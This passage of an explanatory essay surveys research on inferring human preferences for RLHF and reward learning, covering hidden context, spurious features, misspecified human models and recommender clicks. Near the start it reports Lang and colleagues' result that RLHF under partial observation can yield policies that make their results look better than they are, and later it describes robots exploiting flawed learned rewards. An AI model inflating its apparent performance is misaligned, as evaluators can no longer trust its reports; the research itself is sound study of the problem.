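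Lang and colleagues prove that when people see only part of what happened, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to them. If the resulting policy is worse than the true optimum, it makes its results look better than they are, wastes effort on impressing people, or both. If developers know what people believe happened when they see each log, they can sometimes correct for those beliefs and recover the true values. In other cases, different true values would produce exactly the same judgements.

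Evaluators can also differ in ways that nobody records, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority of 60 percent prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for A. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will therefore score B highest. B may be a reasonable compromise, but developers might not realise they had chosen one. The paper proposes estimating a range of values for each answer, which can reveal that people are judging by different standards.

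However, disagreement is hard to interpret, because an even split could reflect either lasting differences between people or a forced choice between answers they would call equal. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity.

Recording one more variable can help, as the exact distance did in football. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of a group whose members differ. In tests on simulated data and on choices between earlier and later rewards, estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data, and adding response times largely corrected the bias. The method assumes a particular model of how people reach decisions, and a slow answer might only mean that someone was distracted.

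### Credit for the wrong feature

A reward model can also reward a feature that only accompanies what people like. Suppose people want accurate answers, and in every recorded comparison the more accurate answer is longer by the same amount. If the reward is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. A model that gives weight only to length will predict new comparisons of this kind perfectly, but it will also reward long answers that are wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar failure in a video game where the coin was always on the right during training, and programs learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

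Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true rewards they knew. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one robot on the fitted model and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
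|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned that moving the spoon in that direction was good, so it gave even more reward for moving it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

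When Tien and colleagues added various kinds of human error to the comparisons, the reward models stayed accurate on the test set but led to much worse behaviour. Accuracy on new comparisons was therefore a poor way to detect the problem, much like accuracy at forecasting goals in the soccer shooting study.

They also hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without seeing that information, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn the correct reward without it.

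Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar effect in language data. They defined a reward that gave a quarter of the weight to an answer's truthfulness and three quarters to how well it followed instructions, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data. A reward model trained at a correlation of 0.6 correctly predicted 67.8 percent of new comparisons with the same correlation, but only 59.7 percent when the two qualities were negatively correlated. The correlation in the full dataset, a public collection called UltraFeedback, is 0.63.

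More data could in principle correct that error, because the two qualities sometimes appeared separately. Confounding is harder to fix. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on everyone's choices may learn that specialised questions should get technical answers, which would not suit a worried patient who asks such a question.

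The experiment used a dataset in which some people wrote ordinary requests and judged the answers by helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them by harmlessness. Another team had added swapped cases, with artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's conversations. When the training data had no swapped cases, none of the three reward models tested reached 55 percent accuracy on them, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose as the training data included more swapped cases. A design that discouraged the model from using the type of request as a clue to the person's aim also improved accuracy.

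All three models had each person's aim as an input, but developers usually don't know that aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how developers collect the data, ideally by assigning requests to people at random. Developers could also vary one feature of an answer at a time. In sport, the equivalent would be a coach sometimes ordering a player to shoot.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

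Many AI researchers have assumed that people choose well apart from random errors. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much harm a wrong assumption does. Like Skalse and Abate, they found that in the worst case a tiny error in the behavioural model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. But their worst case requires a person's choices to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which would be unlikely.

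They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The error in the behavioural model is how far its predicted choices are from the person's real choices, in the situations the person meets. The constant c depends on how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. The result assumes that a change in the reward never makes an action first less likely and then more likely, and that there is enough information to identify the reward. The second assumption excludes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates.

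The guarantee can be so loose that it rules out almost no errors. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the behavioural model's error when the analyst uses the wrong discount factor. With three actions, rewards of up to 7 points, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, that limit is 2,100.

Their experiments are better evidence. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward steadily improved as the behavioural model came closer to the players' real behaviour. However, the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. *Human irrationality* found in simulations that identifying the right type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the bias's estimated strength was wrong.

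A later paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), considers people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. If we know only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, we can learn which option is best for them but not how much better it is, as with a coach who always makes the same choice. If the person settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, how often they choose each option also shows how much they prefer it. An analyst who pooled nine seasons of fourth downs would face the same difficulty if coaches were still learning during that time.

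*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models how people compare answers and lets each evaluator's reliability vary with the context. Reliability can even be negative, meaning the evaluator tends to pick the worse answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that one person may be much more reliable on some kinds of request than on others. These models are more realistic, but the reversal that Mindermann and Armstrong described applies to them too, so researchers still have to assume who is usually right.

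### Clicks and stated interests

Recommender systems have to learn from behaviour that may not match what people want on reflection. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that standard evaluations treat clicks as a true measure of users' satisfaction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such signals give too much weight to fast, emotional reactions. For example, a user might open every alarming headline but still want a calmer feed.

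*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests listed by 698 users of a news service with the articles they clicked on. For 77 percent of users, the category they clicked most was among their listed interests. But the full list of categories a user clicked overlapped much less with the full list of their interests, with an average score of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. A user would score about that if the two lists covered nine categories in total and shared two.

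This gap does not prove that clicks misrepresent what people want. Users can click only on what the system shows them, and a short list of interests can't cover everything they might enjoy. The stated interests may also be less accurate than the clicks. In the tennis experiment, the players' serves were closer to the computed optimum than the targets they had named. To tell which is more accurate, a recommender system would need a third source of evidence, such as asking users later whether they were glad they had read an article.

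### Acting on the inferred reward without a scoreboard

A sports analyst who infers a slightly wrong reward function may rank a player too high or too low. The same error can have much worse effects in an AI system that acts on it, because training pushes the system toward whatever scores highly, including situations where the reward model is badly wrong. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning robot an average score of 45.0 and the properly trained robot 3.4, but their true scores were −42.7 and −5.6. Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, but this made performance even worse in their test.

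Sport also makes some errors easier to notice. Luo and colleagues could see that their algorithm had missed the importance of goals because everyone knows that hockey teams want goals. A similar omission in an office assistant or a medical system might go unnoticed. Even in sport, though, we can't use the score to confirm an inference that a decision maker fears blame.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) proves how much a known reward can matter. To illustrate the result with the blood-pressure example, suppose an AI system can measure its own patients' blood pressure, but the old records omit it and show only that doctors chose A for 25 percent of patients and B for 75 percent. A was the treatment for low blood pressure if a quarter of those patients had it, but B was if three quarters did. A system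 that doesn't know the proportion could get the rule backwards and treat every patient wrongly. If it can observe how patients fare, it can discover the error and still use the records.

Unlike an analyst of old matches, an AI system can also run its own trials. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses experts' records as a starting point for those trials. In the paper's example, a teacher adapts lessons to students' learning styles, which the records omit. The records still show which teaching strategies are ever worth using, so the system can try those on a new student and keep what works. In simulations, this did better than imitation alone or trials alone. However, the method depends on the system seeing a reward after every trial, much as a team sees the score during a match.

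The system can ask people instead. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends choosing questions that quickly narrow down what a particular user wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices. But Shao and colleagues point out that many fields have no expert available to question. Even an honest answer can mislead if the person has seen too little, as the hidden error message shows.

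The system can also stay uncertain. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) calculates upper and lower limits on each action's value when the records omit what the expert saw, and lets the system narrow them by trial. These limits can be very wide. In the soccer example with the hidden gap, players shot in ten of 100 situations and could expect 2.44 goals from those shots. Without further assumptions, the scoring rate if they shot every time could be anywhere from 2.4 percent, if none of the other 90 shots went in, to 92.4 percent, if all of them did. Limits this wide give the system a reason to ask or experiment before acting, but they don't show which action is best.

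### Does passive inference matter to current AI?

One could argue that these lessons matter little for language models, because developers can write down what they want and ask people to compare answers instead of inferring people's aims by watching them. Unlike play data, comparisons can also cover options that nobody would choose in ordinary life. Lang and colleagues cite a theorem that if people see everything and choose according to the Boltzmann formula, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant. That is enough to find the best policy, so the ambiguity from potential shaping does no harm.

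This argument is right about that ambiguity, but the other problems remain. Lang and colleagues describe RLHF and IRL as special cases of the same framework, and both depend on a behavioural model. The robots that spun or missed the patient's mouth had learned from comparisons that, in the main tests, contained no human errors. Confounding can return whenever users write their own prompts, and a written specification doesn't help an evaluator who can't see what the system did.

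Passive inference may also become more important as assistants become more personal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that such assistants will have to infer people's preferences in tasks they are still learning to do well. An assistant that asked about every small decision would be tiresome, so it would have to learn partly from what its user does. Like the data on a coach's fourth-down decisions, its records might then include few examples of each situation and nothing about what the user knew at the time.
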